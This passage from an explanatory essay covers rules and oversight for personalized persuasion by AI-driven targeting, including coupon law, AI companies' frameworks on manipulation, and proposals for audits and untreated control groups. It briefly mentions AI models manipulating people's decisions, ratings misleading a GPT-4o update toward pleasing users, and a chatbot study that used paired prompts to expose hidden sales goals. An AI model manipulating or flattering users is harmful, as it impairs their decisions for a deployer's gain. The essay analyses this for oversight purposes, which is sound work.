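Many uplift campaigns use coupons, which Connecticut and New Jersey treat differently. Connecticut exempts discounts meant to kea customer, attract a new one or win back a lapsed one, provided the shop posts the terms prominently. That describes most of the retention campaigns in the marketing experiments. New Jersey exempts only loyalty programs with uniform terms and discounts based on public criteria that the shop applies uniformly. A causal forest's score is hardly a public criterion, so a New Jersey grocer probably couldn't use one to decide who gets a coupon for coffee. Steptoe, another law firm, argues against such a ban because a coupon for someone who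 hasn't bought a product in months can lead to a purchase that benefits both sides. The counterargument is that a shop can raise its list price and then give discounts to everyone except the people who would pay in full.

### What AI companies have committed to

AI companies' own rules differ on whether persuasion is a serious danger. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous models. The April 2025 version dropped it, and OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework is meant for severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and an ordinary marketing campaign would not cause harm on that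 scale.

Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm at large scale. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but said that nobody yet understood the capability well enough for a commitment. Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers from using its models for manipulation that impairs people's decisions, or for short-term loans whose excessive fees exploit the borrower. Of all the companies' rules, this policy comes closest to covering the lender.

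All three companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that providers of the most advanced models must assess. The code's description of this risk includes personalized targeting and long conversations in which people can't tell that they are being influenced. In Europe, OpenAI must therefore assess a risk that its own framework no longer tracks. But the duty falls on the model's developer, so the code doesn't apply to a lender that combines a modest language model with its own uplift model.

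### Proposals for oversight

Most of these rules depend on someone finding out what a system did. Four proposals would make that easier: public registration of experiments, a permanent untreated group, limits on the outcomes a system may optimize, and audits of whom it targets.

American law already requires registration of most drug trials. If companies also had to list each test, its main outcome and its length before starting, they could no longer report only their successful tests. Regulators could also see which tests concerned debt or gambling. The study of Meta's A/B tests alone covered 181,890 of them, so a register would have to be limited to high-stakes outcomes. A bandit algorithm also has no fixed plan to register, though it can log the probability of each choice. The more serious objection is that people dislike experiments, so the rule would expose companies that test carefully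 to criticism, while a company that texts everyone without a test would have nothing to register. Requiring companies to register large untested changes as well would remove this advantage.

A permanent untreated group would show what a system does to people over years, which one-month tests miss. Suppose a lender has a million customers, sends nothing to 10,000 of them, and records who falls into serious debt. If 5% of the untreated group do, comparing them with the other customers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.6 percentage points. But a system that raised the rate by 20 points among the most vulnerable 2% of customers would raise the average by only 0.4 points, which the comparison would miss more than half the time. If the company knew which groups were likely to be at risk, it could check them separately.

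Withholding a useful treatment also harms the people who go without it. For every 1,000 students left out of the City University of New York's 2018 reminders, about 120 fewer filed for aid on time than if they had been reminded. Withholding a lender's offers is easier to defend than withholding a college's reminders.

Limits on outcomes would change what the lender's model is trained to maximize. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative design follows predictably from business models built on engagement. If they are right, banning one design at a time will leave the incentive in place. A regulator could require lenders and betting companies to train targeting models on later defaults or complaints as well as on borrowing or deposits. Choosing these added measures is difficult because good ones are slow and expensive, and quick ones can mislead,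 as users' ratings did when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. A broad rule would also block harmless uses, such as a clinic's reminders to its patients.

An auditor could check whom a system targets without access to its code, by comparing the people who got the lender's texts with those who didn't, including how each group fared later. Checking for bias requires sensitive data that companies often delete, and impulsiveness and loneliness aren't recorded in any database. A high share of vulnerable people among those targeted doesn't prove abuse, because a good reminder program would also reach forgetful patients first.

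Auditors can avoid some of these problems by inventing customers. They can send a chatbot pairs of messages that differ only in a sentence about money trouble, as the study of hidden sales goals did, and compare the replies. This needs no personal data and takes little time. It works less well on a model that scores months of app use, because the auditor would have to fake that history too.
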